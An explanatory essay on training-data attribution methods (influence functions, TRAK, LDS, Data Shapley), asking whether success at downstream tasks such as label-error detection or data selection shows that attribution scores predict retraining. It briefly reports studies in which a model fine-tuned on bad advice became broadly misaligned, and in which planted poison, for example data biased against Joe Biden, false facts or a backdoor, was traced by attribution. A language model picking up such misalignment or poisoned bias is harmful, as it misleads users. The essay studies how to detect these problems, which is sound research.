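# Does success at downstream tasks show that training-data attribution is correct?

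## What attribution scores claim and what the downstream tasks measure

Training-data attribution methods take a trained machine-learning model, its training set and a behavior of interest, and score each training example for its effect on that behavior. Researchers use the scores to clean datasets, choose data for new training runs, find poisoned examples and, more recently, look for the origin of unwanted behavior in language models. The underlying mathematics comes from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s, and Koh and Liang (2017) applied it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

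Nobody can read the correct attribution scores directly from a model, so people who build attribution methods need indirect evidence that their scores are correct. Very often, they offer the scores' usefulness in downstream tasks as that evidence. Success at these tasks may mean that the scores predict how training on different data would change the model's behavior. It may also mean only that the scores reflect a similarity between some training examples and the behavior that was enough for the task.

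Training a language model on narrow harmful data can cause broad misbehavior, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model fine-tuned on wrong career advice may start to misbehave in conversations about other things. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, in which the model showed misaligned behavior at a rate of around 45%. Removing a random 20% of the data and retraining barely changed the rate. Removing the 20% with the highest attribution scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. The ranking therefore gave some information about the effect of retraining. But a drop of five points is small, and the experiment tested large groups of examples, whereas an attribution method scores each example separately.

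### The counterfactual claim

The usual reading of "responsible" is counterfactual: how would the model have behaved if this example had been missing? Write $D$ for the training set, $\theta(D)$ for the parameters that training on $D$ produces, and $f(q,\theta)$ for a number that measures the behavior on a query $q$, which may be a test image, a prompt or a whole set of prompts. The leave-one-out effect of a training example $z$ is

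$$\mathrm{LOO}(q,z) = f(q,\theta(D\setminus\{z\})) - f(q,\theta(D)).$$

Most methods let $f$ be a behavior surrogate, such as the model's loss on one particular bad answer, because a behavior like "gives bad advice" can't be differentiated. A positive effect then means that training on $z$ made the bad answer more likely than it would have been without $z$. Counterfactual validity is the degree to which scores predict how the model would behave if it had been trained on different data. Leaving out one example is the smallest such change to the data.

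Influence is harder to measure for groups of examples than for single ones. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) takes the ideal measure to be the change in test loss when a whole subset is left out of training. Finding the most influential subset of a given size would then mean searching all subsets of that size. If the effects of individual examples add up, it is enough to pick the examples with the highest individual scores. Nearly every method assumes this, but the assumption can fail badly. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) illustrates the problem with a classifier whose boundary depends on two neighboring points. Removing either point barely moves the boundary, but removing both changes it completely. Each point therefore has a leave-one-out effect near zero, even though the two together determine the boundary.

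Neural networks add another difficulty because the result of training depends on the random initialization and the order of the data. K and Søgaard trained small image classifiers on roughly a thousand handwritten characters and computed leave-one-out effects twice, from different initializations. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated, with rank correlations of 0.037 for digits and 0.004 for letters. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) therefore define the target of attribution as the average behavior over the random choices in training.

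### Scores that avoid retraining

Measuring every leave-one-out effect takes one training run per example. The influence function is an attempt to get the same number from a single trained model. Give $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss. At the old optimum $\hat\theta$ the gradient of the average training loss is zero; the extra weight disturbs this balance, and a first-order expansion shows how far the parameters must move to restore it, namely by $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$. Here $L$ is the loss on one example and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing one of $n$ examples amounts to setting $\epsilon=-1/n$, and the chain rule turns the movement of the parameters into a change in $f$:

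$$\mathrm{IF}(q,z) = \tfrac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta f(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Many papers drop the factor $1/n$, which does not affect the ranking. The training gradient on the right measures how $z$ pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian adjusts for how strongly the rest of the training set constrains each direction, so the same push moves the parameters further in a direction that is hardly constrained. The query gradient converts this movement into an effect on the behavior.

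The derivation requires a strictly convex loss and parameters at its single minimum, and neural networks satisfy neither condition. The formula also leaves out the optimizer, the point in training at which $z$ appeared and, as Bae and colleagues stress, any division of training into stages. The effect of these gaps varies. Koh and Liang found that the formula's estimates closely matched actual leave-one-out retraining for logistic regression on handwritten digits. The correlation was still 0.86 for a convolutional network that had not converged, but that network had just 2,616 parameters. The test also covered only the 100 most influential examples, and it continued training from the old parameters instead of starting from scratch.

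Dropping the inverse Hessian gives gradient similarity, a score equal to the dot product $\nabla_\theta f(q,\hat\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$ or to the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. This score ignores how the other training examples would compensate if $z$ were removed. The cosine also ignores the length of the gradients, so an example with a large error counts no more than a well-learned one whose gradient points the same way. Koh and Liang tested the effect of dropping the inverse Hessian on a classifier that separates 1s from 7s. Every training 7 then appeared to help the model recognize a test 7 and every 1 appeared to hurt, although many of the harmful training images were in fact 7s.

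Representation similarity leaves out more. The score is $h(q)\cdot h(z)$ or the corresponding cosine, where $h$ is the model's internal activations or a text embedding. It uses neither a loss nor a gradient, so it does not distinguish an example that changed the model a lot from one that the model already fit well. If $h$ encodes only the input, the same sentence with opposite labels gets the same score. If $h$ comes from another network, the score does not depend on the trained model at all.

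Self-influence is the influence function with a training example $z$ as its own query and the loss on $z$ as the measured behavior. It is proportional to $\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$ and estimates how much worse the model would do on $z$ if it had never trained on $z$. The value is high for examples that are hard to predict from the rest of the data, such as outliers and mislabeled examples. Because self-influence uses no outside query, it marks an example as unusual without connecting it to bad career advice or any other behavior.

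Three techniques recur in this literature. TracIn adds up gradient dot products over several checkpoints of a training run, weighting each by the learning rate at that point. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) compresses gradients by random projection, approximates the network with a simpler model for which good leave-one-out formulas exist, and averages over a few trained models. EK-FAC approximates the Hessian, which makes influence functions practical to compute for large networks.

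### Checking scores by retraining

Because single leave-one-out effects are so noisy, Park and colleagues proposed a test on larger changes, the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. The tester draws many random subsets of the training data, all of one size (often half of the full set), and trains a model on each. For each subset the tester also adds up the attribution scores of the examples it contains. LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the retrained models' real outputs on the query, averaged over many queries:

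$$\mathrm{LDS}(q) = \rho_{\text{Spearman}}\Big(\big\{f(q,\theta(S_j))\big\}_j,\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{z\in S_j}\tau(q,z)\big\}_j\Big),$$

where $S_j$ is the $j$-th subset and $\tau(q,z)$ is the score of $z$. Suppose four examples A, B, C and D have scores 5, 2, 1 and −3. The pairs AB, BC, AD and CD then have sums of 7, 3, 2 and −2. If the outputs of models trained on these pairs fall in the same order, LDS is 1; if BC and AD change places, it is 0.8. There is a trap in the sign. The formulas for LOO and IF above give the effect of removing an example, while LDS adds up the examples that stay, so removal scores need their sign reversed first.

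LDS also has limitations. It assumes that effects are additive, and because it compares only ranks, a method that overestimates every effect tenfold can still score perfectly. But LDS checks scores against retrained models, which a derivation alone does not do. In their own LDS tests, Park and colleagues found that influence-function estimates did poorly on neural networks for standard vision and language tasks. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, altered TRAK for image generators in ways they call theoretically unjustified. In one comparison on held-out images, this raised LDS from about 22% to about 32%, though even the higher score left most of the ordering unexplained. A respectable derivation therefore does not guarantee counterfactual validity.

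Subset removal is the more direct check. The tester deletes the top-ranked examples for a query, retrains, and checks how the behavior changes. Bae and colleagues do this for 100 correctly classified test examples at a time, checking whether the model now gets them wrong on average over several training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) runs such removals on a small language model's training corpus and notes that, unlike LDS, they delete less than half the data and take out ranked groups, as a practitioner would. It also notes that with a fixed number of passes over the data, a smaller dataset means fewer optimization steps, so part of any change comes from less training. A fair test compares the top-ranked deletion with another of equal size, such as the random 20% in the career-advice experiment.

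All of this takes a lot of compute. Park and colleagues say an LDS estimate needs 100 to 500 trained models. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets and retrained on each at least five times. Retraining a large language model even once can be a burden. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces behaviors of OLMo 2, an open family of language models, to a dataset of 378,341 preference pairs, each with a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. Every proper check required rerunning the preference training in full, so the study verified one behavior thoroughly instead of several. Measuring the exact leave-one-out effect of every pair would have taken 378,341 reruns.

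### How the tasks produce a number

Downstream tasks are attractive partly because some of them avoid this work. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes a typical procedure for label-error detection. The experimenters flip the labels of a random 10% of the training set, compute self-influence for every example, and report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen flipped example has a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

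An alternative is the fraction of flipped labels found after inspecting a given share of the ranked list. Koh and Liang used it on a spam filter with 4,147 training emails, where inspecting emails in order of self-influence found the flipped labels faster than inspecting those with the highest training loss first. They also plotted test accuracy after the repairs, which requires retraining, unlike the AUC or the fraction found.

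The same count can be used for planted poison. *f-INE* (2025) uses an instruction dataset that contains examples written to make a model negative about Joe Biden. Its method ranked more than 60% of these examples in the top fifth, compared with 44% for LESS, a gradient-based method for selecting fine-tuning data, and about 20% expected from a random order. *f-INE* also reports training models with and without the poison, which confirmed that the planted examples had an effect as a group. But the reported fraction is computed only from the ranking and a list of planted examples, and it counts each example equally, however much it contributed. Fact tracing can be evaluated the same way, using examples known to contain a fact instead of poisoned ones.

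In data selection, experimenters rank candidate training data by attribution scores for a target task, train a model on the top-ranked data, and report its accuracy. Nobody can repeat full pre-training for each method at the scale of today's language models, so most studies fine-tune on the selected data or continue training from a fixed checkpoint. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) warns that gains from such light training may not carry over to full-scale training.

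In behavior removal, by contrast, experimenters delete the top-ranked examples, retrain the model, and count how often the behavior still occurs. The misalignment rates in the career-advice experiment come from this kind of test. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, uses it on false facts planted in the training data, for example with Canada in place of Italy. It removes the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity, retrains the model, and measures over five runs how often the model still gives the planted answer. Removing the examples ranked highest by attribution methods lowered this rate more than removing those ranked highest by baseline methods.

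Of the downstream tasks, only data selection and behavior removal involve training a new model. An attribution method can achieve an excellent AUC or find many planted examples even if no one has observed how any single high-scoring example affects the model.

### An "often unclear" connection

Bae and colleagues briefly survey downstream tasks and remark that the tasks' connections to counterfactual prediction "are often unclear". They are equally unsure whether a method that predicts retraining better will also do better at the tasks. In support, they cite K and Søgaard, and Park and colleagues, whose objections differ more than a reader would guess from seeing them cited together.

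K and Søgaard argue against some plausible-looking tests that other researchers had proposed. One test requires that when the query is an exact copy of a training example, that example be ranked the most influential. Their counterexample is a query far from the decision boundary. Removing its copy from the training data leaves the boundary where it was, while removing a different point near the boundary can change the prediction a lot. A score that correctly measured these effects would fail the test. Yet they also reject leave-one-out effects as a gold standard, because of the instability described above. They propose averaging scores over many trained models and judging methods by whether they detect poisoned examples. Detecting poisoned examples is itself a downstream task, so their position is close to the view that usefulness is what matters. Every averaged method passed on their digit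 data, but only gradient cosine and two versions of TracIn passed on their letter data.

Park and colleagues favor evaluating attribution by retraining. They grant that an auxiliary task "can indeed be a useful proxy", but object that the results may depend too much on the task to be compared across settings. They are also wary of judging attributions by eye. Methods based on representation similarity or gradient agreement often found training examples that looked convincing, but in the same experiments these methods could not predict the outputs of retrained models to any meaningful degree.

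In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), every method compared ranked skateboarding scenes at the top for a generated picture of a skateboarder. Some were general-purpose image encoders, which rank by visual similarity alone and don't use the generator. These encoders did relatively poorly when the experimenters measured the effect of removing the selected images.

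## What follows logically from success at a downstream task

Success at a downstream task does not prove that attribution scores are correct, because incorrect scores might succeed too. It could still be good evidence if incorrect scores usually failed the task. The usual defense of an attribution method also assumes that correct scores would succeed, but they sometimes do badly. A made-up dataset of ten examples is enough to show how inaccurate scores can be while still succeeding, and how poorly correct scores can do.

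### Ten training examples

Suppose a training set contains two mislabeled examples, M1 and M2, and eight correctly labeled ones, C1 to C8. We retrain the model without each example in turn and measure the harm that example does to a query by how much the loss on the query falls. M1 does the most harm, followed by M2, then C1 through C8 in order. An attribution method puts the mislabeled examples in the top two ranks but places M2 above M1, and it ranks the correctly labeled examples in reverse, from C8 to C1.

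| Example | M1 | M2 | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 | C6 | C7 | C8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Rank by score | 2 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Squared difference | 1 | 1 | 49 | 25 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 25 | 49 |

There are 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of one mislabeled and one clean example, and the mislabeled one has the higher score in all of them, so the AUC for label-error detection is 1.0. The squared rank differences add up to 170, which gives a Spearman correlation with the true effects of

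$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 170}{10\times 99} \approx -0.03.$$

A perfect detector of wrong labels can therefore have essentially no correlation with the effects of retraining. The AUC does not depend on the order within either group, so 2! × 8! = 80,640 different rankings of these ten examples have an AUC of 1.

An exact reversal is the worst case and a real method is unlikely to produce it, but the AUC doesn't reveal milder failures either. If a method separates the two groups and orders the examples inside each group at random, the AUC is still 1 and the expected Spearman correlation is 0.48. That looks like moderate success at predicting retraining, but the whole correlation comes from the separation, and the method doesn't distinguish one clean example from another. The correlations are lower when wrong labels are rarer. In a large training set with 10% of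 labels flipped, a common choice in these experiments, random order inside the groups gives a correlation of about 0.27 and full reversal gives about −0.46.

Now suppose the scores equal the true effects, so the Spearman correlation is 1, but the two mislabeled examples rank fourth and fifth from the bottom in harm. Each outranks only three clean examples, so 3 + 3 = 6 of the 16 pairs are correct and the AUC is 0.375, which is worse than guessing. Such a dataset need not be unusual. A mislabeled example may be so unlike the query that it has little effect, and correctly labeled examples can do harm, as many 7s did in Koh and Liang's digit classifier. A tester who judged by AUC alone would prefer the method with a correlation of −0.03 to the one that got every effect right.

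### What each task leaves out

Label-error detection depends only on how well the scores split the data in two, while data selection and behavior removal depend on which examples score highest. Suppose an experimenter deletes the two highest-scoring examples of ten, retrains, and finds that a bad behavior has gone. This shows that the model would have behaved differently without that pair. But ten examples form 45 pairs, and the experiment doesn't test the other 44. It also doesn't show which member of the deleted pair mattered or whether the remaining eight examples are ranked correctly.

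Averaging correct scores over queries can also lead to a poor selection. Suppose example A improves a classifier's results on cats by 4 points and B improves them by 3, while C improves its results on dogs by 2. None of them affects the other animal. The averages over cats and dogs are 2, 1.5 and 1, so selecting the top two gives A and B, which do nothing for dogs, even if A alone would have been enough for cats.

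Researchers have studied this kind of failure most closely for Data Shapley, a scoring method from cooperative game theory. Write $v(S)$ for the validation accuracy of a model trained on subset $S$. The Data Shapley value of example $i$ is its average contribution to subsets of every size:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ \operatorname*{average}_{|S|=k-1,\ i\notin S}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

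Some published studies found that selecting data by Data Shapley values works much better than selecting it at random, while others found no advantage. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that even exact values can fail at this task, so errors in computing them are not needed to explain the conflicting results.

Their example has three clients who each own training data, and a validation set with equal parts from sources A, B and C. In one world, each client owns data from a different source, so every additional client raises accuracy by 1/3. In another, clients 1 and 2 both own data from A and B, and client 3 owns data from C. Client 1 now adds 2/3 if it joins before client 2 and nothing if it joins after, which averages to 1/3. The same goes for client 2, and client 3 always adds 1/3. All three clients have the value 1/3 in both worlds,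 so a buyer can't use the values to tell which world this is. But a buyer who can afford two clients should choose differently in each. In the first world, any pair is equally good, because every pair gives an accuracy of 2/3. In the second, the buyer should avoid the pair of clients 1 and 2, which gives 2/3, because either of the other pairs gives 1.

Wang and colleagues prove a general limit on any rule for predicting which of two subsets is better from the Shapley values alone. In the worst case over all possible accuracy functions, the rule's true positive rate and true negative rate add up to at most 1, the same total as for a coin toss. They extend the result to other scores, including the leave-one-out effect. The limit arises because a list of one score per example is too short to preserve the accuracy of every subset. Ten training examples, for instance, have ten scores but 1,023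 non-empty subsets, each with its own accuracy.

This is a worst case, and real learning algorithms are far more regular than an arbitrary function. Wang and colleagues also prove that Data Shapley selects data optimally under certain conditions. Suppose a dataset contains n clean examples and some bad ones, and swapping a bad example for a clean one never lowers accuracy. Selecting the n examples with the highest values is then optimal. Data Shapley is therefore guaranteed to succeed on the kind of dataset that experimenters make by adding noise to good data, so success there is poor evidence of how well it performs on data of uniform quality.

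Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, trace the failures to averaging across validation examples. They plotted the summed values of subsets against the accuracy those subsets gave, and found that subsets with the same sum could have a range of accuracies. The relation was much tighter for a single validation example, where a training example tends to be either consistently good, correcting a wrong prediction or changing nothing, or consistently bad. If this consistency holds, the summed values are provably informative about whether a subset will get that validation example right. Tian and colleagues therefore keep separate values for different parts of the validation set and combine them with concave functions, so that more help for a part that is already well served counts for less. They still estimate the values with ordinary Shapley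 methods, but report much better selection from combining them this way. A bad result in data selection may therefore show only that someone used correct scores in the wrong way.

### Influence depends on the counterfactual

Leave-one-out effects and Data Shapley values can both be exact and still rank the same examples differently, because one starts from the full training set and the other averages over all its subsets. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, turn this observation into a general definition. In their account, "the influence of example $k$ on query $q$" has no meaning until someone fixes three things: the behavior $B$ to measure, the intervention on the example (such as removing it or giving it more weight), and the training process that turns the intervention into a new model. Together these make up a specification $\mathcal S$, and influence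 is the expected change

$$I_{\mathcal S}(q,k)=\mathbb E\big[B(q;\theta^{\mathrm{cf}}_k)-B(q;\theta(D))\big],$$

where $\theta^{\mathrm{cf}}_k$ are the parameters of the counterfactual model. Two methods may then disagree because they have different specifications, or because at least one of them approximates a shared specification badly. Only in the latter case does the disagreement mean that somebody has made an error. Li and colleagues assign the common methods as follows.

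| Method | Behavior | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | Linear readout on the query | Add an artificial loss | One gradient step |
| Gradient similarity | Loss on the query | Give the example more weight | One gradient step |
| TracIn and similar methods | Loss on the query | Give the example more weight | Sum over the training run |
| Influence function | Loss on the query | Give the example slightly more weight | Re-optimization near the old optimum |
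| Leave-one-out | Any behavior | Remove the example | Retraining |

The surprising entry is representation similarity, which seems to involve no counterfactual at all. The derivation is short. Take a fixed feature map $\phi$, such as the activations of a network's last hidden layer, and put a linear readout $f_w(x)=w^\top\phi(x)$ on top of it. Let the behavior be the readout on the query, $f_w(q)$. For training input $x_k$, define an artificial loss $-f_w(x_k)$, which falls as the readout on $x_k$ rises. The gradient of this loss with respect to $w$ is $-\phi(x_k)$, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

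$$w' = w+\eta\,\phi(x_k).$$

The readout on the query then changes by

$$f_{w'}(q)-f_w(q)=\eta\,\phi(q)^\top\phi(x_k).$$

This is the similarity score times a constant that is the same for every training example. The equation is exact because the readout is linear in $w$. Representation similarity is therefore exact influence if influence means the effect of this one artificial step.

Unlike a step on the artificial loss, a step of real training depends on the model's current error on the example. With the squared loss $\tfrac12(f_w(x_k)-y_k)^2$, where $y_k$ is the label, the same calculation gives a change of $\eta\,(y_k-f_w(x_k))\,\phi(q)^\top\phi(x_k)$, so the error multiplies the similarity. An example with a similarity of 0.9 to the query and no remaining error has no effect, while one with a similarity of 0.3 and an error of 2 changes the model's output on the query by $0.6\eta$. A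 wrong label can also reverse the sign of the change. The artificial loss leaves out these effects because it contains no label.

Whether a score measures similarity or influence thus depends partly on which counterfactual one has in mind. This does not show that similarity scores are as good as any others, because the construction works for every score that is an inner product of features. The features can come from a separate text encoder, in which case the model that takes the artificial step is not the model whose behavior needs explaining. It is easy to find some specification under which a score is exact, but the specification must also be one that somebody has a reason to care about. Counterfactual validity concerns training on different data, which fixes most of the specification in advance, and the derivation gives no reason to expect that similarity scores have this validity.

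Li and colleagues then tested how much the specification matters when approximation is not the problem. They used FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, and logistic regression with a small penalty on large weights. This model's training loss has a single minimum, which they could find almost exactly. Each run used 1,000 queries and 20,000 training examples, 1,000 of which were candidates. Starting from the trained model, they changed one part of the specification at a time and compared the rankings by Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

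Changing only the behavior reordered the examples. The rankings by loss on the query and by hard margin, which is the correct class's output minus the largest other output, had a $\tau$ of 0.747. The rankings by loss and by the correct class's raw output, or logit, had a $\tau$ of only 0.408, so they put about three pairs in ten in opposite orders. These two measures can differ because a logit can rise while the competing logits rise with it, leaving the prediction as uncertain as before. Both sets of effects came from the same model and the same exactly computed updates, so approximation error can't explain the difference.

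The choice of intervention also affected the rankings. Exact removal agreed almost perfectly with a tiny change in an example's weight ($\tau$ of 0.980), but the agreement fell to 0.771 for a change ten thousand times as large. Changing the training process made the biggest difference. One gradient step and re-optimization, the counterfactuals behind gradient similarity and the influence function, gave almost unrelated rankings ($\tau$ of 0.043). This comparison is less reliable than the others because Li and colleagues used the inverse-Hessian formula with a stabilizing term to represent re-optimization and did not solve for the new optimum, so some of the gap may be approximation error. A supplementary check on a small convolutional network gave a similar $\tau$ of 0.058.

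The same experiment includes a real case similar to the ten-example calculation. The one-step and inverse-Hessian rankings hardly agreed overall, but their top 5% overlapped by 38%, compared with about 5% for unrelated rankings. Any task that uses only the top of the list would make these two rankings look much more alike than they are. Li and colleagues also found, in experiments with wrong labels and a planted backdoor, that the best behavior surrogate depended on both the method and the task. A method that fails at a task with one surrogate may succeed with another, so a single failure is weak evidence against the method.

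### The argument for judging scores by their usefulness

All of this assumes that people want to predict retraining, and many don't. An engineer with a faulty dataset wants to find as many bad examples as possible per hour of inspection. She reads each candidate and checks the label herself. A false alarm takes a few seconds, and at the end she measures the repaired model on held-out data. She never needs to know what would have happened if the model had been trained without example 4,017. The retraining standard also has problems. In K and Søgaard's experiments, leave-one-out effects from two random initializations were almost uncorrelated. It seems odd to reject a useful tool for failing to predict effects that vary so much with the initialization.

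In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) take this position almost without reservation. They recommend comparing a method's scores with the results of removing data and retraining, to check that the method does what it was derived to do. But when the goal is to debug a model or dataset, they call agreement with retraining "just an intermediate step (a proxy)" and want methods ultimately judged on tasks such as finding mislabeled data. They add that this can change which method looks better, as we would expect from the ten-example calculation.

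Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, reach a similar practical conclusion in a different way. They split the gap between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Three come from differences in what the two methods measure. Influence functions describe a model that continues training from its trained parameters, whereas the usual test retrains from scratch. The stabilizing term in the inverse Hessian keeps the new parameters close to the old ones. And most networks stop training before they reach an optimum, so training further without one example changes the model mainly through the extra training, not the missing example. The other two parts are true errors, one from the first-order approximation and one from solving the equations inexactly. In networks for tasks from regression to language modeling,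 the first three parts accounted for most of the gap.

If influence functions answer another question well, it should be possible to write that question down. Bae and colleagues call their answer the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let $\theta^s$ be the trained parameters, finished or not, and $g(x,\theta)$ the network's output. To find the effect of removing $z$ from $N$ examples, one minimizes

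$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_i\big(g(x_i,\theta),\,g(x_i,\theta^s)\big)\;-\;\frac1N L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

The Bregman divergences $D_i$ penalize changes to the model's predictions on the training data. The middle term rewards a higher loss on $z$, and the last term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the parameters near their old values. Together, the terms push the model to forget $z$ and otherwise stay as it is.

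Influence functions predict the PBRF well. For small fully connected networks on four datasets, their rank correlation with the effects of retraining from scratch was between 0.00 and 0.12, while their correlation with the PBRF was between 0.91 and 0.94. For ResNet-20, a larger image classifier, the correlations were −0.06 and 0.76. The lowest correlation with the PBRF was 0.52, for LeNet, an older convolutional network. Each correlation uses only 20 removed examples, so the exact values are uncertain, but in most cases the difference is too large for that to matter. Bae and colleagues argue that the uses that motivate influence functions "typically do not rely on exact LOO retraining", and they show that both the PBRF and influence functions help find wrong labels.

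Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, argue that the main problem is that influence estimates lose accuracy as training continues. They compare two training runs that start from the same point and use the same batches in the same order, but give one example a slightly different weight. The difference between the runs' parameters can grow exponentially with the total amount of training, as measured by the sum of the learning rates. Once it is large, a first-order estimate made at the start no longer predicts the effect of the changed weight. They tested this on an image classifier and on BERT, a language model fine-tuned to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. For 32 training and 16 test examples, they compared the influence scores with the actual change in loss after every step. For BERT, the correlation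 was high over the first few steps and then dropped quickly to around zero. For the image classifier, it started lower and also faded.

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions predict the effect of a short period of fine-tuning, and that testing them against retraining from scratch is a mistake. They also propose using influence functions to correct wrong predictions through short fine-tuning. Their method relabels the 50 training examples that most support a wrong prediction with the correct answer, then fine-tunes on them for at most 50 steps. For BERT, this worked far more often than relabeling random training examples that shared the wrong label. For the image classifier, where the scores had predicted the effect of fine-tuning less well, the success rate was only about 2% above the random baseline. They suspect that the weaker prediction explains the smaller gain, although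 two models are too few to establish this.

These three works support usefulness in different ways. The textbook allows dropping the counterfactual question for debugging. The PBRF and the fine-tuning result instead replace one counterfactual with another, and both papers check the scores against the replacement by actually changing a model. The two replacements are similar, because taking only a few steps from the trained parameters and penalizing distance from them both keep the change local. Their evidence therefore suggests that the counterfactual test should match the use, not that success at a task can replace the test. For somebody who will fine-tune for 50 steps, a forecast of those 50 steps is more useful than a forecast of retraining from scratch.

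### Uses that need more than usefulness

For debugging, it seems right to judge attribution by its usefulness. The user can recognize a bad example on sight, or at least measure whether the repaired model is better, so the scores only have to help the user find candidates. The same holds for data selection when the buyer trains on the selected data and checks the result. However, usefulness has to be shown again for each new task. Success at finding flipped labels on handwritten digits gives little assurance that a method will find harmful advice in a chat dataset, whereas scores that predicted the results of retraining across many subsets would give at least some.

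Credit is different because who gets what depends on the individual scores, not just on the top of the list. Suppose the eight clean examples in the made-up dataset belong to eight suppliers, and the model's owner pays suppliers more when their data does less harm. Under the scores with the perfect AUC, the supplier of C8, the least harmful example, would receive the least, and the supplier of C1 the most. No later measurement would expose the error, since the payments don't change the model. Even exact scores would not settle every dispute. In the world where clients 1 and 2 own the same data, payments based on Data Shapley would be equal for all three clients, while payments based on leave-one-out effects would all go to client 3, the only one whose departure lowers accuracy. The parties have to agree on which counterfactual defines a fair share before anyone can check such payments.

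Liability also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Mucsányi and colleagues mention copyright as a possible application of attribution, and suggest that an artist might ask whether the developers of an image generator trained it on a certain image and whether it used that image for a certain output. A search of the training set can settle the first question. The second is about whether a model trained without the image would have produced a different output, and a high similarity between the two pictures does not establish that. The artist also can't verify the answer by inspection, as the engineer can with a wrong label.

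Causal explanation is the hardest case for the usefulness standard. In a textbook example, Mucsányi and colleagues imagine that a self-driving car has killed a pedestrian and that investigators must find the training example responsible. They say that nobody in this situation cares how well a method approximates removal and retraining, or whether it does so at all. That is true if the goal is to repair the model. The method has succeeded at this if its scores lead an engineer to a set of mislabeled street scenes and the corrected model brakes in time on held-out tests. But the corrected model might brake in time because the repair taught it something new, while the original mistake came from other data. In that case, investigators who blamed the mislabeled scenes for the car's failure to brake would be reporting the wrong cause.

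## Tests with deliberately wrong labels

After a real failure, nobody knows which training examples were at fault, so an attribution method's answer can't be checked. Experimenters avoid this problem by introducing errors themselves, usually by flipping some labels at random. They then count how many of the flipped examples the method ranks near the top. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and 70 of them are in the top 100 examples. Inspecting those 100 examples would find 70% of the errors, while inspecting 100 random examples would find about 10%.

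This design takes few resources, but it checks rankings against a list of flipped labels, which doesn't include measurements of their effects. What the test shows also depends heavily on the score experimenters use to rank training examples. Some use self-influence, which considers only the prediction on the training example itself. Others estimate how much each training example harms predictions on a separate set of examples, which is closer to the counterfactual question.

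### Why flipped labels stand out

For logistic regression, self-influence has a simple form. Koh and Liang write out the influence function for this model, and if we let the query be the training example itself, their expression becomes (up to sign and a constant)

$$(1-p)^2\; x^\top H^{-1} x,$$

where $x$ is the input and $p$ is the probability that the trained model gives to the label in the dataset. The term $x^\top H^{-1}x$, which statisticians call leverage, is large when the other training examples hardly constrain the model's output on $x$.

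A flipped label usually contradicts what the model has learned from the rest of the data, so $p$ is low. If $p$ is 0.05 for a flipped email and 0.95 for a clean one, the squared errors $(1-p)^2$ are 0.9025 and 0.0025. The flipped email then has the higher self-influence unless the clean one has more than 361 times its leverage. Training loss, $-\log p$, ranks examples in the same order as the squared error, so self-influence can outperform it only if leverage helps identify the flipped labels.

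In Koh and Liang's spam filter experiment, self-influence did find flipped labels faster than training loss. The filter was a logistic regression on word counts, so the formula applies to it directly. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels and repeated the experiment 40 times with different flips, but they plot the gap as curves without reporting its size. The comparison suggests that leverage carries some information about which labels are wrong. It can't show that the scores predict effects on other emails, because neither ranking uses any other email as a query.

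An email can have high self-influence but hardly affect anything else. If an English dataset contains one Finnish email, no other email constrains the weights of the Finnish words, so the Finnish email's leverage is high whether its label is right or wrong. Removing it would change the filter's predictions on Finnish mail but almost none on English mail.

Neural networks trained with the usual cross-entropy loss behave similarly. The gradient for an example contains the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label, so an example with a flipped label tends to have a large gradient until the network memorizes it. The example's effect on another prediction also depends on the direction of its gradient.

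Examples with correct labels can also have large effects. In another experiment, Koh and Liang used the records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 3 of the 24 children in the data had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, so that 3 of the remaining 4 had returned, and a model trained on the reduced data misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four training children had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patients. The three who had returned pushed the model toward the error, and the fourth pushed against it. All four labels were correct, so a person checking them for mistakes would have found none.

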